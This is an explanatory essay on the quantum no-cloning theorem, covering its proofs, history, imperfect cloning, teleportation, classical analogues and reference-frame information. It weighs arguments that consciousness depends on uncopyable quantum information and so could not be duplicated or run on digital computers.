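# Quantum No-Cloning and Consciousness: Could Experience Depend on Information That Cannot Be Copied?

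## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

The no-cloning theorem is a result in quantum mechanics, the physics of light, atoms and other very small systems. It states that no physical process turns one copy of an arbitrary unknown quantum state into two. Several authors have connected the theorem with consciousness, proposing that experience depends on quantum information, or on information that belongs to a point of view, and that nobody could therefore duplicate a mind or run one as ordinary software.

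Ordinary information is easy to copy. A computer file is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and a machine can read every bit and write the same values elsewhere without changing the original. Wootters and Zurek (2025), in *The no-cloning theorem*, contrast this with the quantum case, where a perfect copy of an unknown state is impossible. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes a further limit on using an unknown quantum state stored in a register. Running a computation on the state uses it up, and the only way to recover it for a different computation is to reverse the first one, which erases the answer.

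The question is whether a mind is more like a computer file or an unknown quantum state. A good enough scanner could in principle back up a person if the mind is like a file, but no scanner could if it is like an unknown quantum state. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that anyone who believes perfect brain-copying is impossible must explain what principle rules it out, and that listing practical difficulties is not enough. The no-cloning theorem is the obvious candidate for such a principle.

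### A single photon

When a photon, a single particle of light, meets an excited atom, it sometimes causes the atom to emit a second photon with the same polarisation. In *A single quantum cannot be cloned*, Wootters and Zurek (1982) asked whether a process like this could amplify a quantum state, producing several copies from one, and concluded that it could not.

Polarisation describes how the electric field of light oscillates. As lecture notes from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, explain, one can split that field into two perpendicular components, for a single photon as well as for a bright beam. Write |0⟩ for a horizontally polarised photon and |1⟩ for a vertically polarised one; the bracket simply marks a quantum state. A system with two basic states of this sort is a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its general state is

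a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1.

The numbers a and b, called amplitudes, are complex, so each has a phase as well as a size. When neither is zero, the photon is in a superposition of horizontal and vertical polarization.

Under the Born rule, a detector that sorts photons into horizontal and vertical registers horizontal with probability |a|² and vertical with probability |b|², where a and b are the photon's horizontal and vertical amplitudes. A photon polarised at 30 degrees to the horizontal has amplitudes cos 30° and sin 30°, so the detector registers horizontal with probability 3/4. Afterwards the photon is either horizontal or vertical, and measuring it again only repeats the result. An experimenter could estimate the original angle by measuring thousands of identically prepared photons, but a single photon gives her only one bit, and she can't recover the angle from it.

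It might seem that a qubit is only a bit whose value nobody knows yet. Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, shows why this is wrong, using two states that are each an equal mixture of the basic ones:

|+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

For the photon, |+⟩ and |−⟩ are the two diagonal polarisations. The horizontal-or-vertical detector gives a fifty-fifty result for both, so it cannot distinguish them. If the photon first passes through an optical element that turns |+⟩ into |0⟩ and |−⟩ into |1⟩ (the Hadamard operation), the same detector shows with certainty which of the two states the photon started in. The minus sign therefore marks a real physical difference that the first measurement could not detect.

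The Hadamard operation is an example of unitary evolution, which is how an isolated quantum system changes when nobody measures it. A unitary operation U is reversible and keeps the total probability equal to 1. It is also linear, meaning it acts on each part of a superposition separately: U(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = aU|0⟩ + bU|1⟩. The no-cloning theorem follows from linearity in a few lines.

Two photons together have four basic states, |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩. Some of their joint states are products of a separate state for each photon. Others are entangled, meaning they can't be written that way. The standard example is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. If this were the product of a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and c|0⟩ + d|1⟩, then ad, the coefficient of |01⟩, would have to be zero. But then a or d would be zero, so |00⟩ or |11⟩ would be missing too, and the entangled state contains both. If someone measures one photon of this pair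 and finds it horizontal, the other is horizontal as well. Watrous cautions that this agreement alone isn't strange, since two matching coins in sealed envelopes would show it too. Entanglement differs from ordinary correlation in what people can do with it, such as transferring an unknown state from one particle to another.

Entanglement with the surroundings is what makes superpositions fragile. Suppose a photon in state |+⟩ passes through a material that ends up in state |E₀⟩ if the photon is horizontal and |E₁⟩ if it is vertical. The joint state becomes

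(|0⟩|E₀⟩ + |1⟩|E₁⟩)/√2.

The Hadamard test, which used to give |0⟩ every time, now gives |0⟩ with probability (1 + c)/2, where c is the overlap between |E₀⟩ and |E₁⟩, measured by the real part of their inner product. If the material keeps no trace of the photon, c is 1 and the test still gives |0⟩ every time. If the two states of the material are perfectly distinguishable, c is 0 and the test gives |0⟩ half the time. The photon on its own then behaves exactly like a bit of unknown value. This loss of usable superposition as a system becomes entangled with its surroundings is called decoherence. It is a serious concern for any quantum account of the brain, because the brain is warm, wet and crowded with molecules that could act as the material does here.

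### Consciousness and what it depends on

The arguments here concern phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or there being something it is like to be a system. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines it by example. The sting of a pinched hand and a tune hummed silently are conscious in this sense, but the early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from light on the retina is not. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, in which information is available across a system for reasoning, speech and action.

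Only the person who has an experience can know it directly, and Schwitzgebel lists this privacy among ten features that might be essential to consciousness. An unknown quantum state also resists outside inspection, but the similarity is weaker than it looks. Privacy limits who can know an experience, and two people could still have exactly the same headache, each in private. The no-cloning theorem instead limits how many instances of a state a process can produce. Schwitzgebel also argues that neither introspection nor conceptual analysis can establish which of the ten features is essential.

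Asking whether copying a brain would copy a mind requires the idea of supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger who reproduces an El Greco in every microphysical detail. The forgery must share the original's colours and shapes, because those supervene on the microphysical details, but not the property of having been painted by El Greco, which depends on history. If experience supervenes on the present physical state of the brain, then an exact duplicate of that brain has the same experience. If experience also depends on the past, as authorship does, the duplicate might not have the same experience.

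Supervenience means that any mental difference requires a physical difference, but many physical differences may make no mental difference. So even if nobody can copy a brain exactly, it does not follow that nobody can copy the mind, because an inexact copy might preserve everything that matters to experience. The main disagreement is over how much physical detail such a copy would need to preserve.

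Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, much as a heart is whatever pumps the blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the right organisation of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. Substrate-dependence is the opposing view that consciousness requires a particular kind of physical material or process. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two simulations. A simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. Consciousness is like the hurricane according to substrate-dependence, and like the calculator according to computational functionalism. They say the comparison cannot settle which view is right, because each side's choice of example already assumes its answer. They also warn against the common mistake of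 concluding that any material can play a role because several can.

### The argument, step by step

Most of the proposals have a common form:

1. A conscious state depends on information of kind X.
2. Nobody can copy X, or nobody can write X down as bits.
3. So nobody can duplicate a conscious state.
4. So digital systems cannot have conscious states.

X is usually an unknown quantum state, though some authors use information about a point of view or a direction in space instead. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025) gives a strong version of step 1. It treats experience as a fundamental ingredient of quantum reality and stresses the quantum features that classical systems cannot replicate. Knight (2019) defends both conclusions in *Killing Science Fiction*. He assumes that consciousness arises from an underlying physical state, and argues from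 this that duplicating a brain would not copy a conscious state and that no digital computer could simulate one.

Each step can fail separately. Step 1 fails if experience depends only on features of the brain that survive decoherence, such as which neurons fire and when. Those features are classical, so the no-cloning theorem does not rule out copying them.

Step 2 contains two claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose Alice prepares a photon at 30 degrees and writes the angle on a slip of paper. The slip holds only a few bits, but with it she can make as many such photons as she likes. Bob receives the photon without the slip, and no physical process will let him make a second, independent instance of its state while keeping the first. So a state that Bob cannot copy may still have a description in bits, though he can never obtain that description from the state alone. Watrous explains why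 Bob's inability to copy the state also prevents him from converting it into a classical message from which a receiver could rebuild it. If he could, he could send the message to two receivers and there would be two copies. Dependence on one kind of carrier is a separate property, since an unknown state can move from one particle to another provided that the first particle loses it.

The size of a quantum state's description can also be an obstacle. Describing n qubits generally takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, so 100 qubits need about 10³⁰. Chandaria and colleagues note that if the brain's workings depended substantially on quantum coherence, simulating them on classical hardware would be impractical even if it were possible in principle. The amount of computation required would remain an obstacle even if someone already had a description of the state.

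Step 3 fails if the same state can arise twice without copying, as when two laboratories independently prepare |+⟩. Step 4 fails if digital systems could have conscious states that do not depend on X. Step 1 rules this out only if it covers every possible mind, not just minds like ours.

### Three different conclusions

Three conclusions often appear together in this literature but need different support: that nobody can duplicate a conscious state, that no digital computer is conscious, and that only brains are conscious.

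The claim about digital computers does not establish the claim about brains. Chandaria and colleagues discuss two quantum theories of consciousness, one from Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff and one from Hartmut Neven, and observe that both rule out consciousness in AI running on classical bits but allow for conscious machines built from qubits. Schwitzgebel similarly notes that Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, two of the best-known deniers of machine consciousness, restrict their doubts to standard twentieth-century computer designs. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) grade objections by whether they challenge only computational functionalism or rule out digital consciousness altogether. They find that the grade for the objection that consciousness requires quantum computation depends on whether a quantum computer counts as digital.

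Uncopyability does not distinguish brains from everything else, either. *What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer* (2026) speculates about a conscious subject that is entirely quantum. The no-cloning theorem would apply to its states, so it could not pass copies of unknown information between its parts and would have no retrievable records of its past. Such a subject may well be impossible, but if it existed, it would be an uncopyable mind without a brain.

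Someone could also believe that only brains are conscious and still think that minds can be duplicated. Suppose experience requires the chemistry of living neurons, and that this chemistry works classically. Then no computer, quantum or classical, would be conscious. But a machine that could put the right molecules in the right places would produce a second conscious brain, and the no-cloning theorem would not rule this out.

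## The no-cloning theorem: what it forbids and what it allows

### How physicists found it

Physicists proved the no-cloning theorem at least twice before it became well known. James Park published a proof in 1970, in the first issue of *Foundations of Physics*, while studying whether a measurement could leave a quantum system undisturbed. If an experimenter could copy the system's state onto a second system, she could measure the copy and leave the original alone. Park showed that no single interaction can copy every state. He mentioned the result in neither his abstract nor his conclusions, and hardly anyone noticed it. Ortigoso (2017) reconstructed the proof in *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem* and counted 11 citations of Park's paper, none of them for no-cloning.

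The theorem became famous because of a scheme for sending messages faster than light. In 1981 the physicist Nick Herbert submitted a paper to the same journal describing a device he called FLASH. Suppose Alice and Bob share two photons in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and travel far apart. If Alice measures whether her photon is horizontally or vertically polarized, Bob's photon ends up as |0⟩ or |1⟩. If she measures along the diagonals instead, his ends up as |+⟩ or |−⟩. Her choice of measurement could stand for "yes" or "no", but Bob cannot read it from one photon, because his horizontal-or-vertical detector gives each result half the time, whichever measurement Alice made.

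This would change if Bob could turn his photon into ten perfect copies and send them all to that detector. If Alice had measured horizontal-or-vertical, all ten results would agree. If she had measured along the diagonals, each result would be random, and the chance of all ten agreeing would be 1 in 512. Bob would almost always know her choice at once, however far away she was. Even two copies would give him some information. *Quantum cloning*, by Scarani, Iblisdir and colleagues, works through a two-copy version in which Bob's results never disagree for one of Alice's choices and disagree half the time for the other.

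Peres, in *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name*, recalls refereeing Herbert's paper and recommending publication although he knew it was wrong. He expected that finding the error would lead to progress. The other referee, GianCarlo Ghirardi, identified the error and recommended rejection. *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning* (2013) reproduces a letter from the journal that credits Ghirardi's report, dated 22 April 1981, with the first proof of the theorem, though Park had proved it earlier. Wootters and Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, published refutations of Herbert in 1982, in papers that the two journals received six days apart.

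### The proof from linearity

A controlled-NOT operation, or CNOT, acts on two qubits. It flips the second qubit if the first is |1⟩ and leaves it alone if the first is |0⟩. If the second qubit starts as a blank |0⟩, the CNOT copies both basic states:

|0⟩|0⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩.

Now let the first qubit be |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The CNOT is linear, so it acts on each part of the superposition separately:

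|+⟩|0⟩ = (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 → (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

This is the entangled pair from Herbert's scheme. Two copies of |+⟩ would be a different state:

|+⟩|+⟩ = (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2.

An experimenter could tell the entangled pair from two true copies by sending both photons to horizontal-or-vertical detectors. The results disagree half the time for true copies, but always agree for the entangled pair. So the CNOT has failed to make a second |+⟩. The first photon is no longer in |+⟩ either, because entanglement with the blank photon causes decoherence, as entanglement with the material did in the earlier example.

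The same thing happens for any superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The CNOT produces a|00⟩ + b|11⟩, whereas two copies would be

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩.

The two expressions match only if a or b is zero, which means the photon was in a basic state to begin with. The same is true for any machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩, not just the CNOT, because it must respond to a superposition linearly. As Scarani and colleagues explain, every operation that quantum mechanics allows, including measurement, is equivalent to a unitary operation on a larger system that includes the apparatus. The proof therefore applies to more elaborate equipment too. If the machine ends in different states for |0⟩ and |1⟩, it also becomes entangled with the photons.

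### The proof from overlaps

Another proof shows exactly which pairs of states no machine can copy. It uses the inner product, a number s that measures how much two states overlap. For two photons polarised at an angle θ to each other, s = cos θ. Identical states have s = 1, and perpendicular polarisations have s = 0. Physicists call states with s = 0 orthogonal, and these are the only states that a measurement can distinguish with certainty.

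The proof needs two facts. Unitary evolution never changes the inner product of two states, and the inner product of two joint states is the product of the inner products of their parts. Suppose a machine could copy both |ψ⟩ and |φ⟩, whose overlap is s, onto a blank |B⟩:

|ψ⟩|B⟩ → |ψ⟩|ψ⟩ and |φ⟩|B⟩ → |φ⟩|φ⟩.

Before copying, the two joint states have inner product s × 1 = s, because the blank is the same in both. Afterwards, their inner product is s × s = s². So s = s², which is true only if s is 0 or 1. For |0⟩ and |+⟩, which are 45 degrees apart, s is about 0.71, and a copier would have to reduce it to 0.5.

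Fenyes (2010), in *Limitations on Cloning in Classical Mechanics*, gives a version that includes the machine. If m is the overlap between the machine's two final states, the condition becomes s = s²m. For any s strictly between 0 and 1, m would have to be 1/s, which is impossible because 1/s is greater than 1 and an overlap cannot exceed 1.

The proof shows that a copier fails even if its designer knows that the photon is in one of just two specific states, as long as those states overlap. It also suggests that copying fails because it would shrink the overlap and so make the states easier to tell apart. Ten copies of |0⟩ and ten copies of |+⟩ have an overlap of only about 0.03, so a measurement could distinguish them almost perfectly, which no measurement on a single photon can do.

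### Which states a machine can copy

Park, and later Wootters and Zurek, noted that a device designed for one particular state can copy that state, which is why Alice's slip of paper was enough. Bob doesn't need to know the state exactly. If he knows only that a photon is either |+⟩ or |−⟩, he can apply the Hadamard operation to turn it into |0⟩ or |1⟩, copy it with a CNOT, and apply the Hadamard operation to both photons to turn them back.

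So for any given state, some process would copy it, but someone without a description of the state has no way to choose the right process. This matters for minds because nobody prepares a brain in a chosen quantum state, and nobody would have a description of the state it is in.

Computers copy orthogonal states, and a CNOT can do this perfectly. Files, printed letters and computer memories can be copied, even though they all obey quantum mechanics, because the different states of classical information are, in effect, orthogonal quantum states. Ortigoso quotes this explanation from Nielsen and Chuang's standard textbook.

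The physicist Eugene Wigner came close to the theorem in 1961 while thinking about life. Scarani and colleagues recount that he tentatively identified an organism's living state with a single quantum state, then noticed that hardly any unitary operation would turn one such state into two. He concluded that reproduction "appears to be a miracle from the point of view of the physicist". Wigner was wrong to assume that reproduction must copy an organism's full quantum state. DNA stores information in the order of molecules along a strand, and a cell can copy that order without copying the quantum state of every atom. Anyone who argues from no-cloning to the uniqueness of minds needs a similar premise, that the relevant property of a mind depends on its full quantum state.

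### Imperfect copies

The theorem rules out perfect copies of arbitrary states. In 1996 Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery asked how good an imperfect copy could be. The usual measure is fidelity, the probability that a copy passes a test for the original state. If the original photon was polarised at 30 degrees, the copy is tested with a detector set to 30 degrees. A photon with completely random polarisation has a fidelity of 1/2.

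Some simple strategies already do better than that. A machine could choose at random among all possible polarisation measurements, measure the photon, and prepare two new photons in the state it found, which gives an average fidelity of 2/3. It could also leave the original alone and add a photon in a random state. Picking one of the two at random would then give an average fidelity of 3/4. Bužek and Hillery's machine uses one extra qubit and produces a superposition, achieving a fidelity of 5/6 for both photons, whatever the original state. If an experimenter tests both output photons for the original state, both pass with probability 2/3 and exactly one passes with probability 1/3, so each photon passes with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

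No machine that treats all states and both copies equally can exceed a fidelity of 5/6. One proof starts from Herbert's scheme. Scarani and colleagues report that if such a machine exceeded this limit, Bob could use it to receive a message faster than light.

The best possible fidelity for turning N identical qubits into M is

F = (MN + M + N) / (M(N + 2)).

Turning one qubit into two gives copies with a fidelity of 5/6. Turning one into ten gives 0.7, and as the number of copies grows without limit, the fidelity falls towards 2/3, the same as measuring the original and preparing new qubits from the result. Fidelity is much higher with more originals. With 100, even an unlimited number of copies can each have a fidelity of 101/102, or about 0.99. This is why telephone companies can amplify light signals in optical fibres. A pulse typically reaches the amplifier with about 100 photons, all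 in the same state, so the photons the amplifier adds are nearly perfect copies.

Other machines can make perfect copies of states from suitable sets, but they sometimes produce nothing.

If a mind depended on quantum information in a large system, an imperfect copy would be unlikely to be good enough to reproduce it. If a system has d perfectly distinguishable states, the best fidelity for turning one copy into two is (d + 3)/(2(d + 1)), which equals 1/2 + 1/(d + 1). For 100 qubits taken together, d is about 10³⁰, so the fidelity is almost exactly 1/2. A machine could do practically as well by sending the original to one of two outputs at random and filling the other with noise. The prospects are better if the system consists of many small pieces that are not entangled with one another, because a machine could then copy each qubit with a fidelity of 5/6. Whether the errors mattered would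 depend on how sensitive experience is to the exact state.

### Mixed states and broadcasting

Both proofs concern pure states, the most complete descriptions quantum mechanics can give of a system. A system entangled with its surroundings has no pure state of its own, and anything as warm as a brain is surely entangled in this way. Physicists describe such a system with a mixed state, written as a table of numbers called a density matrix. For a photon's polarization, the table is two by two. Its diagonal entries give the probabilities of horizontal and vertical polarization, and the other two record any superposition between them. The state |+⟩ has 1/2 in all four places, while a bit of unknown value has 1/2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

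Mixed states allow a weaker kind of copying, called broadcasting. A machine broadcasts a state if each of its two outputs, examined alone, is in that state, even if the two are correlated. Suppose a photon is horizontal (|0⟩) with probability 3/4 and vertical (|1⟩) with probability 1/4. A CNOT gate can turn it into a pair that is |00⟩ with probability 3/4 and |11⟩ with probability 1/4. Each photon alone has the right probabilities, so the gate has broadcast the state. It has not cloned the state, because independent copies would sometimes differ and these photons always match. For pure states, broadcasting and cloning are the same, because a system in a pure state cannot be correlated with anything else.

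Barnum, Caves and colleagues, in *Noncommuting mixed states cannot be broadcast*, proved that a single machine can broadcast either of two mixed states if and only if their density matrices commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result. Commuting density matrices amount to probability distributions over the same set of distinguishable alternatives, and a machine can copy whichever alternative is present. A single machine can clone two mixed states only under the stricter condition that they are identical or orthogonal.

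A little noise therefore does not make quantum information copyable. Slightly noisy versions of |0⟩ and |+⟩ still do not commute, so no machine can broadcast them. Complete decoherence removes this obstacle. If the surroundings have recorded whether a photon is horizontal or vertical, its density matrix has zeros off the diagonal, and all density matrices of that form commute.

### Teleportation

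Quantum teleportation moves an unknown state from one carrier to another, using two classical bits and one shared entangled pair. Suppose Alice has a qubit Q in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, and neither she nor Bob knows a or b. She also holds qubit A of an entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and Bob holds the other qubit, B. Written in the order Q, A, B, the joint state is

(a|000⟩ + a|011⟩ + b|100⟩ + b|111⟩)/√2.

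Alice first applies a CNOT that flips A if Q is |1⟩:

(a|000⟩ + a|011⟩ + b|110⟩ + b|101⟩)/√2.

She then applies the Hadamard operation to Q. Collecting the terms according to the state of her two qubits gives

½ [ |00⟩(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) + |01⟩(a|1⟩ + b|0⟩) + |10⟩(a|0⟩ − b|1⟩) + |11⟩(a|1⟩ − b|0⟩) ].

Next Alice measures both her qubits with horizontal-or-vertical detectors and sends Bob the two results. Each of the four possible outcomes has probability 1/4. Bob's qubit is now in the corresponding state in round brackets, and he corrects it as follows:

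- If the results are 00, he does nothing.
- If they are 01, he swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩.
- If they are 10, he reverses the sign of |1⟩.
- If they are 11, he makes the swap and then reverses the sign.

In every case his qubit ends up as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩.

Alice's measurement leaves Q as |0⟩ or |1⟩, with no trace of a or b, so she no longer has the state and two copies never exist. The measurement also uses up the entangled pair. The four outcomes are equally likely whatever a and b are, so the two bits alone contain no information about the state, and someone who intercepted them could not rebuild it without Bob's qubit. Bob can't find out a and b either, since measuring his qubit gives him at most one bit (the Holevo bound).

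Until the message arrives, Bob's qubit behaves like a bit of unknown value, so teleportation cannot send signals faster than light. Watrous stresses that the protocol moves quantum information, not matter. If Q was entangled with something else beforehand, Bob's qubit takes over that entanglement. Bob's qubit doesn't have to be the same kind of object as Alice's, so a photon's state could end up in an atom. So if a mind depended on an unknown quantum state, the theorem would rule out duplicating the state but not transferring it.

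### Classical information has limits too

The no-cloning theorem has classical versions, although authors who connect it with consciousness often treat it as unique to quantum physics. Suppose a coin comes up heads with probability p. Someone tosses it, seals the result in a box and hands the box over without revealing p. No machine that works for every p can turn this box into two boxes that each independently contain heads with probability p.

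Dan Piponi shows that it can't, in a comment on an article by Baez (2023), *Cloning in Classical Mechanics*. Let h be the probability that the machine outputs two heads when the original box contains heads, and t the probability that it does so when the box contains tails. Two independent copies would require

ph + (1 − p)t = p²

for every p. Setting p = 1 gives h = 1, and setting p = 0 gives t = 0. That leaves p = p², which is false for any coin that can land either way. This is very close to Park's quantum proof, which compares amplitudes in the same way. The machine could open the box and match what it finds, but then the two boxes would always agree. That would be broadcasting, not cloning.

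Jennings and Leifer (2015), in *No Return to Classical Reality*, prove a similar result for classical particles that follow Hamiltonian mechanics, the standard equations of motion for systems without friction. They define an overlap F, from 0 to 1, between two probability distributions over a particle's position and momentum. Hamiltonian motion moves probability like an incompressible fluid, so F stays the same. Copying would change F to F², so it is possible only if F is 0 or 1. They conclude that no-cloning is not intrinsically quantum.

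In a toy model by the physicist Robert Spekkens, a particle sits in one of four cells, and a law of nature prevents anyone from having more than one bit of information about which one. Someone might know that it is in cell 1 or 2, or that it is in cell 1 or 3. These two states of knowledge overlap, because both include cell 1, so nobody can distinguish them with certainty or clone them. Fuchs and Stacey (2016), in *QBism*, note that the model qualitatively reproduces more than two dozen quantum phenomena, including no-cloning and a form of teleportation. It cannot reproduce violations of Bell inequalities, which are correlations between distant particles too strong for any local theory of this kind to explain.

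For exact classical states, the answer depends on what counts as copying. Fenyes shows that Hamiltonian mechanics does not allow cloning if only the original and the blank take part. He compares cloning without a machine to expecting a second set of wooden blocks to arrange itself into a copy of a tower. Adding a machine makes cloning possible for many classical systems, but the machine must have at least as many independent variables as the object it copies. *A Physical Perspective on Classical Cloning* (2018) constructs explicit physical processes that do this and finds that thermal noise corrupts the copies.

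Yao (2023), in *Phase spaces that cannot be cloned in classical mechanics*, adds the requirement that the copying happen continuously over time, and finds that no machine can then clone a simple pendulum over its whole range of motion. The positions of a pendulum that can swing all the way round form a circle. If we run the copier on every position around that circle, the blank starts in the same position each time, but its final positions must go round the circle once to match the original's. No continuous process can turn a path that goes round zero times into one that goes round once, so the copier cannot exist. The same argument rules out a broad class of approximate copiers.

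Yao admits that this is counter-intuitive, since it seems that someone could measure a pendulum and set another one swinging to match. He leaves open how to reconcile that intuition with the result. Computers avoid the problem because they copy only a few separate, settled states, such as a coin lying heads or tails on a table, and friction helps keep a system in such a state. Continuous motion can always copy a finite set of these states. The obstacle also disappears for a system that stays within a small enough region of its possible states.

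### What is distinctively quantum

In the coin example and the toy model, nobody can copy the probability distribution, but the distribution leaves out a definite fact. The coin in the box is either heads or tails, and a machine that opens the box can copy that. In the toy model, the particle is in one particular cell, and only the special law prevents anyone from finding out which. Any two complete classical descriptions are either identical or perfectly distinguishable, so F = F² holds automatically and puts no limit on copying them.

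Pure quantum states are different because, in standard quantum mechanics, they are complete descriptions. If a photon is in the state |+⟩, there is no further fact about whether it is really horizontal or vertical. Yet |+⟩ partly overlaps with |0⟩, so no single machine can copy both. The distinctively quantum result is that one machine cannot copy two different states, even fully specified ones, unless they are orthogonal.

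For this reason, randomness in the brain is not enough to make a mind uncopyable. If a neuron fires with some unknown probability, nobody could recover that probability from a single firing, just as nobody could recover p from a single toss. But if the probability depends on classical features of the cell, such as the number of channels in its membrane, a machine could in principle measure those features and build a second cell with the same probability of firing. To conclude from the no-cloning theorem that a mind cannot be copied, someone would have to show that experience depends on quantum states that overlap without being identical.

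Physicists also disagree about whether a pure state completely describes a system. Fuchs and Stacey defend QBism, the view that a quantum state expresses an agent's expectations about what will happen when she acts on a system, and is not a property of the system. They take the success of Spekkens's model as evidence that quantum states are a kind of information. Jennings and Leifer point to a theorem by Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph which, under assumptions they consider reasonable, implies that the quantum state is an objective property of an individual system. Proposals that base experience on the brain's quantum state need something like this second view. If the QBists are right, a brain has no quantum state apart from someone's expectations about it, so it is hard to see how its experience could depend on such a state.

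## Information tied to its carrier: reference frames and indexicals

Some theories of consciousness rely on a limit on what kinds of object can hold a given piece of information, rather than on no-cloning. This limit applies to gloves and gyroscopes as well as to photons, and it does not by itself prevent copying.

### Telling a stranger which way is left

Suppose Alice is exchanging text messages with a stranger on a distant planet, and there is no object that both of them can see. She wants to tell him which of his hands is the left one.

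Peres and Scudo point out in *Unspeakable quantum information* that dictionaries define unknown words using known ones. This fails for "left" and "right", which somebody has to explain by pointing to an object. Alice could write that the human liver is on the right side of the body, but this helps only a reader who has a human body to examine.

Which hand is the right one is a single bit of information, but a stranger can learn it only if the message takes a suitable physical form. Collins, Diósi and colleagues note in *Quantum Gloves* that Alice could send bits as gloves, with a right-handed glove for 0 and a left-handed one for 1. One glove would then show the stranger which hand was which. If she sent the same bits as black and white balls, he would receive every 0 and 1 correctly but still wouldn't know.

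A plain spinning disc does not work either, although it seems to have a handedness. If we reflect the disc through its centre, moving every part to the opposite side, it looks and spins as before, so we cannot use it to distinguish left from right. The disc works if Alice writes UP on one face and DOWN on the other. If it turns clockwise when seen from the UP face, its reflection turns anticlockwise when seen from that face.

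The one way to manage with text alone is to use the weak interaction, the force responsible for some kinds of radioactive decay, because it treats left and right differently. Alice could describe a suitable experiment and tell the stranger how to tell left from right by the result. This works because the same law of nature holds on both planets, which gives Alice and the stranger a common standard. Whether someone can put a piece of information into words therefore depends on what the sender and receiver already share.

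### Where ordinary qubits belong

Bartlett, Rudolph and Spekkens (2007), in *Reference frames, superselection rules, and quantum information*, call information fungible if the means of encoding it does not matter. A bit, for example, can be a magnetisation on a tape, a voltage on a wire or the position of a bead on an abacus. Non-fungible information can be encoded only in certain physical properties. If Alice and Bob are in separate spaceships and cannot see the stars, Alice cannot describe a direction to Bob using bits. She has to send something that points, such as a gyroscope. To synchronise their clocks, she has to send something that oscillates.

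A direction is always relative to some other object, such as a set of gyroscopes in the laboratory, and a time is relative to a clock. These objects are reference frames. According to Bartlett and colleagues, what makes information non-fungible is that it makes sense only relative to a particular type of frame.

Peres and Scudo call the same two kinds of information "speakable" and "unspeakable". *Aligning Spatial Frames Through Quantum Channels* recounts that Peres tried "indiscrete" before settling on "unspeakable", a play on the title of a book by the physicist John Bell.

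Bartlett and colleagues class an unknown qubit as speakable, even though nobody can convert it into a classical message. They write that unspeakable quantum information is to regular quantum information as a direction in space is to a string of bits. Regular quantum information is therefore fungible, so a photon's polarisation, an atom's energy levels and an electron's spin can all hold the same amplitudes a and b. Gisin, in *Quantum gloves*, agrees that qubits in the abstract, like bits, have no particular physical form and point in no direction. Any real qubit needs some reference frame. An experimenter who stores a superposition in an atom's energy levels, for example, needs a clock to control it, but she can choose a different carrier, and with it a different frame.

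Other definitions are looser. Girolami, in *A measure of Quantum Unspeakable Information*, calls information unspeakable if nobody can encode it in a sequence of bits. Fields and Marcianò (2019), in *Sharing nonfungible information requires shared nonfungible information*, say the 2007 review defines non-fungible information as information that Alice and Bob can share only by exchanging a physical system. They conclude that "transferring a qubit is transferring nonfungible information". This follows from their paraphrase but contradicts the review, because an unknown qubit can be sent with any suitable quantum carrier, while a direction needs a carrier that itself points in a direction. *How to quantify coherence* (2016) keeps the original distinction and defines unspeakable information by its need for certain physical properties.

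### Communicating without a shared frame

An electron can act as a very small gyroscope because it has spin. A measurement along any axis finds the spin pointing one way or the other along that axis. Write |0⟩ for up and |1⟩ for down along Bob's vertical. A spin that points at an angle θ from his vertical is in the state

cos(θ/2)|0⟩ + e^(iφ) sin(θ/2)|1⟩,

where φ is the compass bearing towards which it leans. The half-angles mean that two spins are orthogonal when they point in opposite directions, not when they are at right angles.

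Suppose Alice sends Bob a one-word message, using a spin that points up along her own vertical for "yes" and down for "no". Bob does not know how her ship is oriented, so he must average over all possible directions (θ, φ) of the spin. The diagonal entries of the spin's density matrix are cos²(θ/2) and sin²(θ/2), which both average to 1/2. The other two entries depend on φ, which takes every value equally often, so they average to zero. The result is the density matrix of a bit of unknown value. It is the same for "yes" and "no", so Bob cannot learn which she sent from any measurement.

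Complete decoherence produces the same matrix. Bartlett and colleagues explain the parallel by noting that the spin here is correlated with Alice's reference frame, which Bob cannot access, instead of with its surroundings.

Alice can get round the problem by encoding her message in the relation between two spins. The singlet, the entangled state (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2, is the same in every orientation, so averaging over rotations does not change it. Two parallel spins stay parallel however Bob's ship is turned, and a measurement can always distinguish them from a singlet. Alice can therefore use the singlet for "no" and parallel spins for "yes". With three spins she can even send an unknown qubit. Ordinary arrows would allow something similar, because Bob can measure the angle between two arrows without knowing which way Alice was facing.

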